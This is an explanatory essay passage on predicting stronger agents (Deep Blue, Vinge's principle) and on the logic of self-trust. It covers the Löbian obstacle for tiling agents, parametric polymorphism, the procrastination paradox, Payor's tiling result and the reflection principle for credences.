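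By this formula, Deep Blue's score against Kasparov in 1997 corresponds to a rating lead of only 58 points, and its score in 1996 to a deficit of 120. Six games are too few for a reliable estimate, but neither match justified much confidence about the next result between them. Deep Blue was nearly certain to beat ordinary players, including most of the people who built it.

A player's record also goes out of date. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. *Chess and Informatics* reports that he won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5–1.5, and that ten years later the program Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former candidate for the world championship. The 1997 Deep Blue had little public record of its own. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, outsiders knew only that IBM had remade the chess chip and hired the grandmaster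 Joel Benjamin full-time to test the machine and improve its chess knowledge.

### Coins, pinballs and thermostats

Some readers doubt that skilled players are special, because many processes have a predictable overall result and unpredictable steps. In the 2012 rerun of *Belief in Intelligence*, one reader points out that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads. Another reader of the essay mentions a pinball, which bounces unpredictably but still ends up in the hole at the bottom.

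These objections refute the claim that unpredictable steps with a predictable result are a sign of intelligence. But a forecast about coins follows from the probabilities of the separate tosses. In a thousand independent tosses at 1/2 each, the number of heads will be between 450 and 550 more than 99% of the time. As another commenter replies, we could in principle forecast the pinball's path in the same way, from the chances of each bounce. In the chess example, however, the observer's probabilities for the separate moves lead to the wrong forecast. To forecast correctly, she needs to know that the player is trying to win.

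*Belief in Intelligence* uses a drive to the airport to show what confidence in an outcome requires. A visitor to a strange city doesn't know which way the friend driving her will turn at any junction, but she is confident that they will reach the airport. She would be just as confident if they had started from another district. She assumes that her friend wants her to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. If any of these assumptions is false, she may miss her flight.

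A thermostat is a closer parallel than the coin. One commenter observes that we can predict a room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on, because the thermostat switches the heating on or off as the temperature requires. On this view the chess player and the driver aren't mysterious either, since they also vary their actions with the circumstances to produce the same result. This seems right, and it explains why we can leave the circumstances out of the forecast. But we still have to learn how strong a given player is from its design or record.

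### Where the pattern breaks down

Even a weak player can predict many of a champion's moves. If the champion's king is in check and there is only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can predict it. Yudkowsky can also predict that Kasparov won't make a move that allows checkmate on the following turn. He is less sure that Kasparov won't leave his queen open to capture, because Kasparov might have a reason that Yudkowsky has missed.

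Weaker players also find strong moves. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a talk on the statistics of chess, describes modern engines as vastly stronger than any human and measures human players partly by how often they choose the engine's first choice. But being right most of the time is not enough to match a strong player. Someone who guessed each move with 90% accuracy would get every move right in a 40-move game only about 1.5% of the time, and a single bad move can lose the game.

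Failing to predict another player's moves also doesn't show that the other player is better. The same talk has a second measure, which also counts a move as a match if the engine values it the same as its first choice. When two moves are equally good, an observer may fail to guess which one the engine will play and still play just as well herself. To predict an opponent exactly, she would even have to foresee the opponent's mistakes, which she doesn't need to do to win.

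The pattern disappears if a game is simple enough. Two careful people can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can surprise them with a better move. The pattern also disappears as the observer improves. *Vingean Agency* describes a range of cases, from an Alice who knows everything Bob knows and more to one whose behaviour Bob can predict completely. *Relative Abstracted Agency* describes a similar range of methods, from reasoning about something's goals to simulating it. An observer who can simulate the engine doesn't need to reason about its goals.

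To predict that a player will win, we also need to know its goal. If someone reversed the sign of a chess program's evaluation function, the same powerful search would find losing moves. Arbital notes that we can sometimes recognise good design without knowing what it is for. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently without knowing what it powered. We would then have some expectations about how the machine worked, but not about what outcome it was built to produce.

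Skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at another. Deep Blue's results supported forecasts about chess games from the normal starting position, but not about Go or about chess games it started without its queen. A strong engine with that handicap can lose to an amateur, although programmers have built engines specifically for handicap games.

### Is this Knightian uncertainty?

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, for which we have probabilities, from uncertainty that we have no sound way to quantify. Some critics think Vingean uncertainty is better understood as Knightian uncertainty. They are concerned more with how to play than with who will win. Someone who reaches a seemingly won position against a much stronger opponent may have good reason to distrust it, because the opponent chose to allow it. An estimate of "55% to win" doesn't show how far it could shift if there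 were a trap, so these critics would replace it with a range, such as 45% to 65%.

They would also like to value each position given that this opponent let it arise. This is hard because the value of one position then depends on the values of many others. For example, a puzzling queen sacrifice is more suspicious from a player who had several good alternatives than from one who was already losing.

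A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* argues that the Dutch book argument fails against a better-informed opponent. Suppose our observer will buy or sell, at 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A wins. The engine's owner can buy from her when the engine picks A and sell to her when it picks B, and will profit 95% of the time. To stop losing money on average, she would have to pay no more than 5 cents and charge at least 95. Another commenter objects that somebody who keeps such a gap between her buying and selling prices will also turn down combinations of bets that guarantee her a profit.

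A range seems reasonable for a single unfamiliar position against an opponent who may have set a trap. It is less useful for an ordinary game between two players with long records, because the Elo formula gives one number for the expected result, and anyone can check that number against thousands of games.

### Vinge's principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises the argument about Deep Blue's builders. In a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict a more intelligent agent's exact moves, because otherwise it could make those moves itself. The argument shows only that the weaker agent's predictions must fail in some positions, so it may still predict forced or obvious moves.

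In theory, a person could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by carrying out the program's steps on paper, as a reader of the Arbital entry objects. The entry allows for this by excluding help from machines. But Deep Blue could examine 100 million moves a second, or 18 billion in three minutes, and a person who spent one second on each would need about 570 years. The principle therefore concerns bounded agents, who have to finish their predictions in time to use them.

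Being able to predict a victory without predicting the moves matters most when an agent builds another agent or rewrites its own program. IBM's team had to decide whether Deep Blue was ready for the rematch without knowing which positions it would face or what it would play in them. They could examine its search and the results of its test games, but insisting on approving each move beforehand would have limited them to moves they could judge for themselves. Any agent that wants a successor more capable than itself is in the same situation. Researchers who study such agents have made it a design requirement, known as Vinge's principle, that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its exact actions. This requirement affects what an agent can ask of a proof that its successor is safe.

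## Why can a reasoner not simply prove that its successor's proofs are sound?

A proof seems to be what an agent needs to approve a successor without predicting its actions. The three-line proof about the sorting program covered every list of surnames without going through any of them, and a similar proof might cover everything a successor could do. In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to design an agent that relies on such proofs. Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop, according to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" refers to a repeating pattern in which an agent approves a successor much like itself, with similar goals, and the successor does the same.

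### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent reasons in a formal theory T, whose axioms cover arithmetic and whatever the agent knows about its surroundings. Its goal can be written as a sentence G. It takes an action only if it has found a proof in T of "if I take this action, then G".

Suppose the agent, A, runs the heating in a greenhouse, and G is "the greenhouse never freezes". A is deciding whether to hand over at midnight to a successor, B, which has the same rule, axioms and goal but a faster processor. If B can't find a proof for any action in time, it leaves the heater at a setting that A has already proved safe. Under its rule, A may hand over only if it can prove "if B takes over, then G".

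A could easily check B's action if it could see the action and its proof in advance. Suppose B sets the heater to 60% and has a 400-line proof that this setting leads to G. Each line of a formal proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so A can check the lines one by one and copy them into its own proof, without having to decide whether proofs in T are trustworthy in general.

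But B will choose its setting from midnight temperatures that A hasn't seen, using proofs that A hasn't had time to find. By Vinge's principle, A has to describe B's action in general terms, as "whatever B does". Its argument then goes like this:

1. B will do b, for some b, and it will do b only if it has found a proof in T of "if B does b, then G".
2. So T proves "if B does b, then G".
3. So if B does b, then G.
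4. B does b, so G.

A can establish step 1 by reading B's program, and step 2 restates part of it. Step 3 moves from the existence of a proof to the truth of what it proves. A person would hardly notice this step, but A has to justify it in T and no longer has a particular proof to copy. So A needs the general claim that whatever T proves about B's actions is true.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why A can't have this. Let □φ stand for the sentence "T proves φ". A theory with enough arithmetic can express this sentence, because we can encode proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem is:

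If T proves "if □φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

So T can prove that its proofs of φ would be reliable only if it already proves φ itself. The argument uses three facts about proofs:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A. Checking a proof is a finite computation, and T can prove the results of finite computations.
- T proves that if □(if A, then B) and □A, then □B. To get a proof of B, we put the two proofs together and add one line.
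- T proves that if □A, then □□A. This is the first fact again, except that T itself proves it.

It also needs a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if □S, then φ". S refers to itself, much as the program D that made the sentence-sorter fail referred to its own text, and S can be constructed in a similar way. Now assume that T proves "if □φ, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves S. Then T proves "if □S, then φ", because the two are equivalent. T also proves □S, by the first fact, so it proves φ. The second and third facts let T carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves "if □S, then □φ".
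2. T proves "if □φ, then φ" by assumption. Joining this to step 1, T proves "if □S, then φ".
3. That sentence is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
4. By the first fact, T proves □S.
5. From steps 2 and 4, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then "if □φ, then φ" amounts to the claim that T is consistent. If T proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

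In the greenhouse, B might turn off the heater and open the vents. A wants to show that if T proves this is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves that conditional only if it already proves that the action is safe. If the night is freezing, A might instead try to prove that B won't open the vents, because there is no proof that doing so is safe. But an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that even one sentence has no proof in T would prove that T is consistent, and T can't prove its own consistency.

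This is the Löbian obstacle, and it arises even if B is an exact copy of A. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes agents that can't justify even obviously safe changes to their own programs.

The obstacle applies only to the general claim, which covers proofs of any length. For any particular number n, T can prove "if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ". Only finitely many strings are that short. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and if none is, T can prove that by checking them all.

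Considering only proofs of limited length, which are all a real machine has time for, helps less than it seems to. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that for standard theories, the shortest proof that there is no contradiction of up to n symbols grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. An agent limited to proofs of a million symbols may therefore be unable to prove that a successor using far longer proofs is sound, and the ability to use longer proofs is one reason to build a successor.

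### Weaker theories for each generation

The simplest way around this is to give the successor a weaker theory. Start with T0, and let T1 be T0 with the added principle that whatever T0 proves is true. Let T2 add the same principle about T1, and so on. If A reasons in T10 and B in T9, A can justify step 3, because T10 contains the principle it needs about T9. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, because no theory here has to prove its own soundness.

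Each generation can prove less than the one before, even though the design was supposed to let agents improve. After ten handovers the agent reasons in T0. It can still run the greenhouse, but it can't approve another successor in this way. Starting with all of the theories T0, T1, T2 and so on helps only a little. The agent can then approve a successor that uses T1,000,000, but it has to pick some number, and each later successor has to use a lower one.

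### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's idea of parametric polymorphism lets every generation keep the same theory. The theory, which we can call K, has an extra symbol κ (kappa) for some whole number that it doesn't specify. It also has a limited principle of trust:

If κ is greater than 0 and K proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

To see how this helps, suppose that each agent runs the greenhouse for one night and then hands over. In this simplified version, an agent acts only if it can prove in K that the greenhouse will be safe for the next κ nights. Here is A's argument for handing over to B tomorrow:

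1. A's own heater setting keeps the greenhouse safe tonight. A proves this directly.
2. If κ is 0, there is nothing more to show.
3. If κ is greater than 0, B will act only if K proves that the κ nights from tomorrow are safe. By the principle of trust, the κ − 1 nights from tomorrow are safe.
4. Together with tonight, that makes κ nights.

B can use the same argument about its own successor, so the chain never has to end.

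We can check that the principle is true for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the principle makes no claim, so all of K's axioms are true, and so are its theorems. If κ is 1, the principle requires only that K's theorems be true when κ is 0, which we have just shown. The same step takes us from 1 to 2, and so on. A's proof therefore covers any number of nights. The principle also avoids Löb's theorem, because K can't prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it would prove its own consistency.

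Each use of trust lowers κ by one. This is safe for the greenhouse agent because a night has also passed, leaving one fewer to guarantee. Suppose A instead asked another machine for a theorem and received only the answer "K proves it", without the proof. A would learn the theorem with κ − 1 in place of κ, but no night would have passed. An agent that relied on several such answers in one evening would fall short of the κ nights it had to guarantee.

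### What the agent must know about its surroundings

Fallenstein and Soares treat later versions of an agent as ordinary parts of its environment. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, summarises their result that some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves in environments about which they can prove certain basic facts. He shows that one kind of causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, is such an environment. His agents are "meliorizers", which look for proofs that a new plan improves on one they already have and don't have to prove that it will reach a fixed goal.

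These constructions avoid the obstacle within a model, but they require the agent to prove certain facts about its environment. This is easier in a diagram with a known structure than in a real environment such as a greenhouse.

MIRI also tried to implement this sort of reasoning in proof-checking software. In a reply to reviewers published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, MIRI argues that such work shows that useful self-reference is possible in practice, although Gödel's theorems rule it out in full generality. It adds that a follow-on project had run into many practical problems.

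### The procrastination paradox

If we give agents more trust in their successors, they may never get anything done. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone presses a button, and the day doesn't matter. Each day, the agent may leave the job to the next day's agent, which follows the same rule, only if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. Otherwise, it presses the button itself.

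Now let each agent trust the proofs of the next one. On Monday, the agent reasons as follows:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses the button, the job is done.
3. If it waits, it will have a proof that the button will get pressed later. I trust its proofs, so the button will get pressed.
4. Either way the button gets pressed, so I may wait.

Tuesday's agent and every agent after it reason the same way, so no agent ever presses the button, although each has a proof that some agent will.

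The paradox affects consistent theories as well as those with unrestricted trust in their own proofs, which are inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Herreshoff found a chain of theories that, unlike the countdown from T10, doesn't run out. In outline, each theory contains the principle that the next one's theorems are true unless some number reached so far encodes a contradiction in set theory. Each theory can check that no such number has come up yet, so it trusts the next one. The chain would end if set theory contained a contradiction, and set theory can't prove that it doesn't. This is enough to show that the theories are consistent, but consistency doesn't make everything they prove true. If the agents in the button problem use these theories in turn, each agent proves that it may wait.

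*A simple model of the Loebstacle* describes the resulting choice. The strongest ways to restore self-trust lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can let an agent put off a task indefinitely because it always trusts its successors to do it.

A deadline removes the paradox. If someone has to press the button by Friday, Friday's agent can't leave it to a later one, so it presses the button, and the earlier agents can safely wait. Penalising delay may also be enough. In a discussion under *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant thinks it is probably possible to prove that an agent acts well if events in the distant future make little difference to how it values the outcome. They think we might want such values but aren't sure. Such values would imply that, for some length of time, a wonderful civilisation that lasted that long and then died would be almost as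 good as one that lasted forever.

Parametric polymorphism also prevents the delay if we change the goal to "someone presses the button within κ days". K can't rule out that κ is 0, in which case the button must be pressed today, so the agent can't prove that waiting would meet the goal. *Vingean reflection*, in a later list of open problems, credits a modified version of Herreshoff's chain with the same success, so neither the Löbian obstacle nor the procrastination paradox is strictly unsolved. One thing researchers still want, according to the list, is "naturalistic self-trust", roughly the ability to rely on one's own reasoning as one relies on any other dependable part of the world.

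### The chocolate game and Payor's result

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* uses a simple game to isolate the problem of approving a successor. A program is either offered chocolate, which it should accept, or shown another program's code and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. It wins if it would accept chocolate and so would every program that a chain of accepted successors could lead to. We would also like it to accept a wide range of successors.

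Every program in this table accepts the chocolate. They differ in which successors they accept.

| The program X accepts Y if | Does X accept a copy of itself? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| (It never accepts anyone) | No | X can never improve |
| Y has exactly the same code | Yes | X rejects a Y that differs only in a comment |
| T proves that Y wins | No | The Löbian obstacle |
| T proves that Y accepts the chocolate and only accepts successors that X accepts | Yes | No successor can ever accept a program that X would reject |

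Wei Dai suggested the program in the last row, which wins if T's theorems are true. Suppose X accepts Y, and Y accepts Z. Since Y accepts only what X accepts, X accepts Z as well, so Z also accepts the chocolate and is no less strict than X. The same argument applies to every later program in the chain. This restriction on what successors can accept is a drawback if later programs might recognise safe successors that the original couldn't.

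James Payor adapted this game in May 2025 in *Working through a small tiling result*, which begins with the program in the third row and shows why that program rejects itself. To accept itself, the program would need a proof in T that it wins, and so a proof in T that every Y that T proves to be a winner is a winner. But T can prove that a program Y that refuses the chocolate doesn't win, so T would have to prove that T never proves the false sentence "Y wins". By Löb's theorem, T would then be inconsistent.

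Payor changes what the program has to prove. Call a program "good" if it accepts the chocolate and, for every successor Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is good. The definition refers to itself only inside a statement about what T proves, so the same kind of construction that produced Löb's sentence S makes it legitimate. The new program accepts the chocolate, and it accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good.

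Does it accept itself? T has to prove that the program is good:

1. It accepts the chocolate. T can prove this by reading the code.
2. For every Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is good. But this is the program's rule for accepting Y, so T can prove it immediately.

So T proves that the program is good, and the program accepts itself. This requires showing that whenever the program accepts a successor, there is a proof that the successor is good, but it doesn't require showing that proofs in T are reliable.

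We still have to assume that T's theorems are true to conclude that every program in a chain will accept the chocolate. T proves that the first successor is good, so if T's theorems are true, this successor accepts the chocolate and has its own proof about the next one. The program can't prove that T's theorems are true, so the designer assumes it on the program's behalf. Whether this counts as self-trust depends on whether we wanted the program to know that its descendants are safe or only to behave in a way that keeps them safe.

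The new program accepts the original program and every successor that the original would have accepted. Its definition of "good" refers to itself, but Löb's theorem makes all the properties that fit the definition provably equivalent. One reader had objected that the program might accept its own copies but not programs with another version of "good", and withdrew the objection because of this equivalence.

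Payor notes that the basic idea had appeared 13 years earlier and calls the result brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that there is a proof that Y is good. To accept it, T would have to show that whenever it proves there is such a proof, there really is one, and Löb's theorem rules out this kind of trust too.

The same definition gives the wrong result on the button problem. A program is "good" here if it presses the button or leaves the job to a successor that T proves to be good. A lazy program that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself is therefore good if T proves that it is good. T can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the lazy program is good. Payor's method works in the chocolate game because any failure would happen at a definite step, and a proof about that step rules it out. In the button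 problem, the failure is that nobody ever presses the button, which doesn't happen on any particular day.

### Does stable self-improvement need separate study?

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano asks how to build an agent that is willing to modify itself and very probably keeps the same goal afterwards. He accepts that an agent can't formally believe "anything that I believe is true", and that reasoning under logical uncertainty raises open questions, but he isn't convinced that self-modification deserves special attention now. He sees it as one kind of decision under logical uncertainty, which a system with human-level reasoning ought to handle like any other. Researchers would then either solve the problem on the way to building such a system or be able to hand it to the system. MIRI took a different view in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014),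 which gives reasoning about successors its own section next to the one on logical uncertainty.

In the reply *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein describes being moved by Christiano's argument towards a three-stage plan. People would build an agent about as good as a human at mathematical philosophy. The agent would make some tens of significant improvements to itself, and would then devise a way of making decisions that was reliable enough for much faster self-improvement. Fallenstein had at first thought the initial agent was probably too hard to build. The plan only postpones the problem of self-trust, because somebody still has to judge whether the agent's philosophy is reliable.

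People seem to manage without proving that their future reasoning is sound. A student, for example, can predict that she will finish an essay tomorrow and act on that prediction. This is a good reason to think that a capable agent could also trust itself, at least well enough for ordinary purposes.

Self-modification may demand more reliability than ordinary purposes do. If each change has an independent one in a thousand chance of corrupting an agent's goal, thirty changes will leave the goal intact about 97% of the time, but a million will almost certainly corrupt it. Even a one in a million chance per change gives about a thousand failures in a billion changes. This supports Fallenstein's preference for only tens of improvements before the agent looks for a better method, and shows why an unlimited series of changes might need something close to proof.

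A reader of Payor's post suggests accepting a successor if its chance of failure is provably below a limit that shrinks with each generation. If the limits are 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 2,000, then 1 in 4,000, and so on, their total is never more than 1 in 500, however long the chain. Payor replies that we would still need a reason to trust the probabilities. An agent that underestimated every risk could appear to meet the limits while becoming steadily less safe.

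Some changes don't require self-trust. A comment on *Trustworthy automated philosophy* considers an agent that replaces the program it uses to verify proofs. If the agent proves that the new verifier only accepts theorems the old one would have accepted, it doesn't have to prove anything about the code that might later replace the new verifier. The new verifier could be much faster, which would help a bounded agent, but like Wei Dai's program, it never accepts anything its predecessor would have rejected.

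### A limit of proof or of self-trust?

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, but it doesn't show that those proofs are unreliable. Most mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are true, and so that everything those axioms prove is true, even though this confidence doesn't come from a proof within the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent can't act on that kind of confidence, because its rule requires a proof in T for everything it does. If we add to T the axiom that whatever T proves is true, we get a stronger theory, and the same question arises about its proofs.

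So the obstacle is best read as a limit on agents that demand proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski (2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but adds that Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their properties. An agent that avoids the obstacle still needs a reason to trust its successor, and statements about its own probabilities can also produce paradoxes.

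The procrastination paradox isn't limited to proof in the same way. Someone who is 99% sure every evening that she will start work tomorrow can also put it off for years. Unlike the button agent, though, she can count the days on which she was wrong and lower her confidence. The agent's proof that somebody will press the button is as valid in T on the thousandth day as on the first, and its rule gives it no way to treat the delay as evidence against that conclusion.

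## Can a reasoner trust its later beliefs without knowing what they will be?

On most subjects, a person has good reason to prefer tomorrow's opinion to today's, because by then she will know more. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this preference into a rule, the reflection principle. Write P_now for her present credences and P_later for her credences at some later time. For any sentence A and any number r, the principle requires

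P_now(A given that P_later(A) = r) = r.

Suppose our bettor gives a credence of 0.1 to A, the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and will run a program overnight to find the digit. She thinks the program has a 99.1% chance of printing the right digit and a 0.1% chance of printing each of the nine wrong ones.

| The program prints | Credence today that it will | Tomorrow's credence in A |
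|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.991 |
| Some other digit | 0.9 | 0.001 |

She doesn't know whether her credence in A tomorrow will be 0.991 or 0.001, but she trusts either one. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if A is true. If its price will be refunded unless tomorrow's credence is 0.991, she should pay 99.1 cents for it today. If it will be refunded unless tomorrow's credence is 0.001, she should pay a tenth of a cent. For a ticket with no refund, she should still pay only ten cents, which matches her credence today of 0.1. The principle always requires today's credence to equal the average of tomorrow's possible credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and here 0.1 × 0.991 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1.

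### Where the principle comes from

We can derive the principle for an agent who expects to learn something true and to revise her credences by the standard rule.

1. She will learn exactly one of the results E1, E2, ..., Ek. They exclude each other, one of them must be true, and she will learn the true one.
2. If she learns E, her new credence in A will be P_now(A given E). This rule is known as conditioning.
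3. She knows what that number is for each result, so she can pick out the results that would give her a credence of r. Her later credence will be r exactly when one of these is true.
4. Given any one of these results, the probability of A is r. Given only that one of them is true, the probability of A is an average of these equal numbers, which is also r.

*Distorted Reflection* lists both the probability axioms, which we used in step 4, and conditioning among the norms for an agent in a Bayesian model.

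The derivation works in the digit case if we treat all ten outputs as open possibilities, as Hacking proposed. But when a change of credence comes from harder thinking, several of the steps can fail. Step 1 needs a complete list of results, and somebody working on Goldbach's conjecture may think of an argument that she couldn't have described beforehand. Step 3 requires her to know how much each result would support A, which can take as much work as the thinking itself. For example, she may have to read a long proof to know how far it would convince her. Step 4 relies on the addition axiom, which a bounded reasoner's credences may violate.

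Van Fraassen gave a betting argument for the principle. Suppose the bettor puts a value of only 60 cents on the ticket on A that is refunded unless her credence in A tomorrow is 0.991. A bookmaker buys one from her at that price. If the program prints a 7, her credence tomorrow will be 0.991, and he will then sell her an ordinary ticket on A for 99.1 cents. The payouts on the two tickets cancel, so she loses 39.1 cents. If the program prints anything else, she refunds the 60 cents and breaks even. To make her lose in that case too, he also sells her, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the program prints a 7. She then loses 21.1 cents if it prints a 7 and 2 cents if it doesn't.

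*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) replies that this argument needs doubtful assumptions about the agent's infallibility. Without them, someone who obeys the axioms and revises by conditioning is not open to a sure loss, even if she violates reflection, while someone who revises by any other rule still is. On this view, the betting argument supports conditioning but doesn't separately support trust in one's later credences.

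### Drugs, forgetting and bias

In 1991 David Christensen objected to the principle with the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who expects to take it tonight can predict that she will soon have a credence of 0.99 that she can fly. She shouldn't have that credence now, even on the assumption that the drug will work.

William Talbott's objection, from the same year, relies on ordinary forgetting. A person who has just eaten spaghetti for dinner is certain that she did. A year from now she will have forgotten the meal, and her credence that she ate spaghetti that evening will match how often she eats it, perhaps 0.1. She can foresee this, but it gives her no reason to be less certain now.

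A foreseen bias has milder effects. Suppose the bettor has already bought a ticket on 7, and thinks there is a 10% chance that wishful thinking will leave her with a credence of 0.991 tomorrow whatever the program prints. Her credence that she will end up at 0.991 is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The probability that she ends up there and the digit is a 7 is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.991, or about 0.099. So if she supposes today that she will be 99.1% sure of a 7 tomorrow, her credence in a 7 on that supposition should be only about 0.52. Her expected credence for tomorrow is now about 0.19, but her credence today should stay at 0.1.

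Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of these examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disrupt his judgement. He defended the principle again, this time without betting arguments and in a form that also covers vague opinions. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes the original version as being about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. If we restrict the principle to such changes, the drug is no longer a counterexample. But the reasoner must then judge which changes are favourable, and the biased bettor will go wrong if she overlooks her bias.

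Forgetting has a neater solution. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) proposes that when we completely defer to an adviser's judgement, we should believe roughly what we expect she would believe if she also had any evidence that we have and she lacks. Applied to a later self, this gives a version of reflection that allows for lost information. If the diner's later self, a year from now, also knew that she ate spaghetti tonight, she would agree with her present self. A bounded agent may have to delete old results to make room for new ones, and this version lets it trust its later judgement while still believing a theorem that it has proved today and will forget tomorrow.

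### Trust without certainty about oneself

A reasoner may also doubt whether her credences are the right ones for her evidence. Dorst argues in *Evidence* that such doubt is often reasonable and that the reflection principle rules it out. The principle here refers to the credences her evidence supports, whatever they are, instead of her later credences.

Suppose you and Imani share the same evidence, and one of you is "the expert", meaning that her credences are the ones the evidence supports. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you give that claim a credence of 0.5. You both know all of this. You then learn that the expert gives a credence of 0.5 to "Imani is the expert". Reflection requires your credence to be 0.5 as well. But Imani's credence is 1, so the expert must be you, and your credence should drop to 0. Dorst proves more generally that anyone who obeys reflection must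 be certain that her evidence supports certainty about which credences it supports.

His replacement uses a lower limit instead of an exact value. Writing P for the credences that the evidence supports, the basic version, Simple Trust, is

P(A given that P(A) is at least t) is at least t.

This gives sensible answers about Imani. You already knew that the expert's credence was at least 0.5, so learning this leaves your own credence at 0.5. If you learn that it is at least 0.7, the expert must be Imani, and you should become certain of it. The full principle, Trust, requires the same after you learn anything else.

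Limits work better than exact values because the expert's exact credence in A can turn out to be lower than you expected. That counts against A if the expert tends to have higher credence in truths than in falsehoods. Learning only that the credence is above some limit cannot count against A in this way.

Trust still constrains a reasoner quite tightly. If she should be at least 90% confident that her evidence supports a credence of at least 0.9 in A, then her credence in A should be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Dorst also proves that Trust is exactly the condition needed for the conclusion of Good's theorem, that a reasoner should always prefer to use free evidence. A generalised version of Trust keeps her present rational credence within the range of her possible later ones.

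More controversially, Trust implies that whenever someone should be sure of a claim, she should also be sure that she should be sure of it. Dorst's reasoner must also obey the probability axioms, which make her certain of every theorem, so Trust alone doesn't explain how to reason about uncomputed digits. But a similar condition, with a lower limit in place of an exact value, appears in the theorem about logical inductors below.

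### A credence that changes what it is about

Even a perfectly clear-headed reasoner can have good reason to distrust one of its later credences. Suppose the agent running the greenhouse knows that the plants will freeze tonight unless the heater comes on. At midnight it will turn the heater on if its credence in S, "the plants will freeze tonight", is 0.5 or more, and leave it off otherwise. So S is true exactly when the agent's midnight credence in S is below 0.5.

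Suppose this afternoon that the midnight credence in S will be 0.6. Reflection then requires a credence of 0.6 in S on that supposition. But at 0.6 the heater comes on and the plants survive, so the right credence is 0. Supposing only a lower limit doesn't help, because S is also certainly false if the midnight credence will be at least 0.5.

At midnight, the agent can't have a stable credence in S if it knows exactly what that credence is. If the credence is below 0.5, it can work out that the plants will freeze, so it should be certain of S. If the credence is 0.5 or more, it can work out that they won't, so its credence should be 0.

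Logicians can produce the same problem without a heater by writing a sentence equivalent to "the probability of this sentence is below 0.5". They use the same method that let the program D refer to its own text. The sentence resembles the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which Alfred Tarski used in the 1930s to show that a consistent and sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences.

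### Knowing one's own credences to within any margin

Tarski showed that a language can't contain its own truth predicate. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the usual ways around this result, such as discussing truth only in a separate, richer language or accepting that some sentences are neither true nor false. In the draft, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz instead show that a language can contain a symbol for its own probability function, along with accurate information about that function's values.

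The information has to stop just short of exact. For all fractions a and b, their condition is

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

If a reasoner's credence in A is 0.3, the reasoner is certain that this credence is between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it doesn't have to be certain that the credence is exactly 0.3.

We can use this to find the right credence in a sentence S that is equivalent to "P(S) < 0.5":

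- If P(S) were 0.4, the reasoner would be certain that P(S) was between 0.3 and 0.45. It would then be certain of S, so P(S) would be 1. The same problem arises for anything below 0.5.
- If P(S) were 0.6, it would be certain that P(S) was between 0.55 and 0.7, and so certain that S was false. P(S) would then be 0, and the same goes for anything above 0.5.
- If P(S) is 0.5, it is certain only of ranges that extend to both sides of 0.5. It can then give a credence of 0.5 to "P(S) < 0.5", as it must, because that sentence is equivalent to S.

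The contradiction depended on knowing which side of 0.5 the credence was on, and no margin, however narrow, settles that.

Christiano and his co-authors prove that a suitable probability function exists for the whole language, but no program could compute it, because it is fully coherent about arithmetic. The function also describes what a reasoner knows about its present credences, and does not specify how those credences should relate to the results of further thought.

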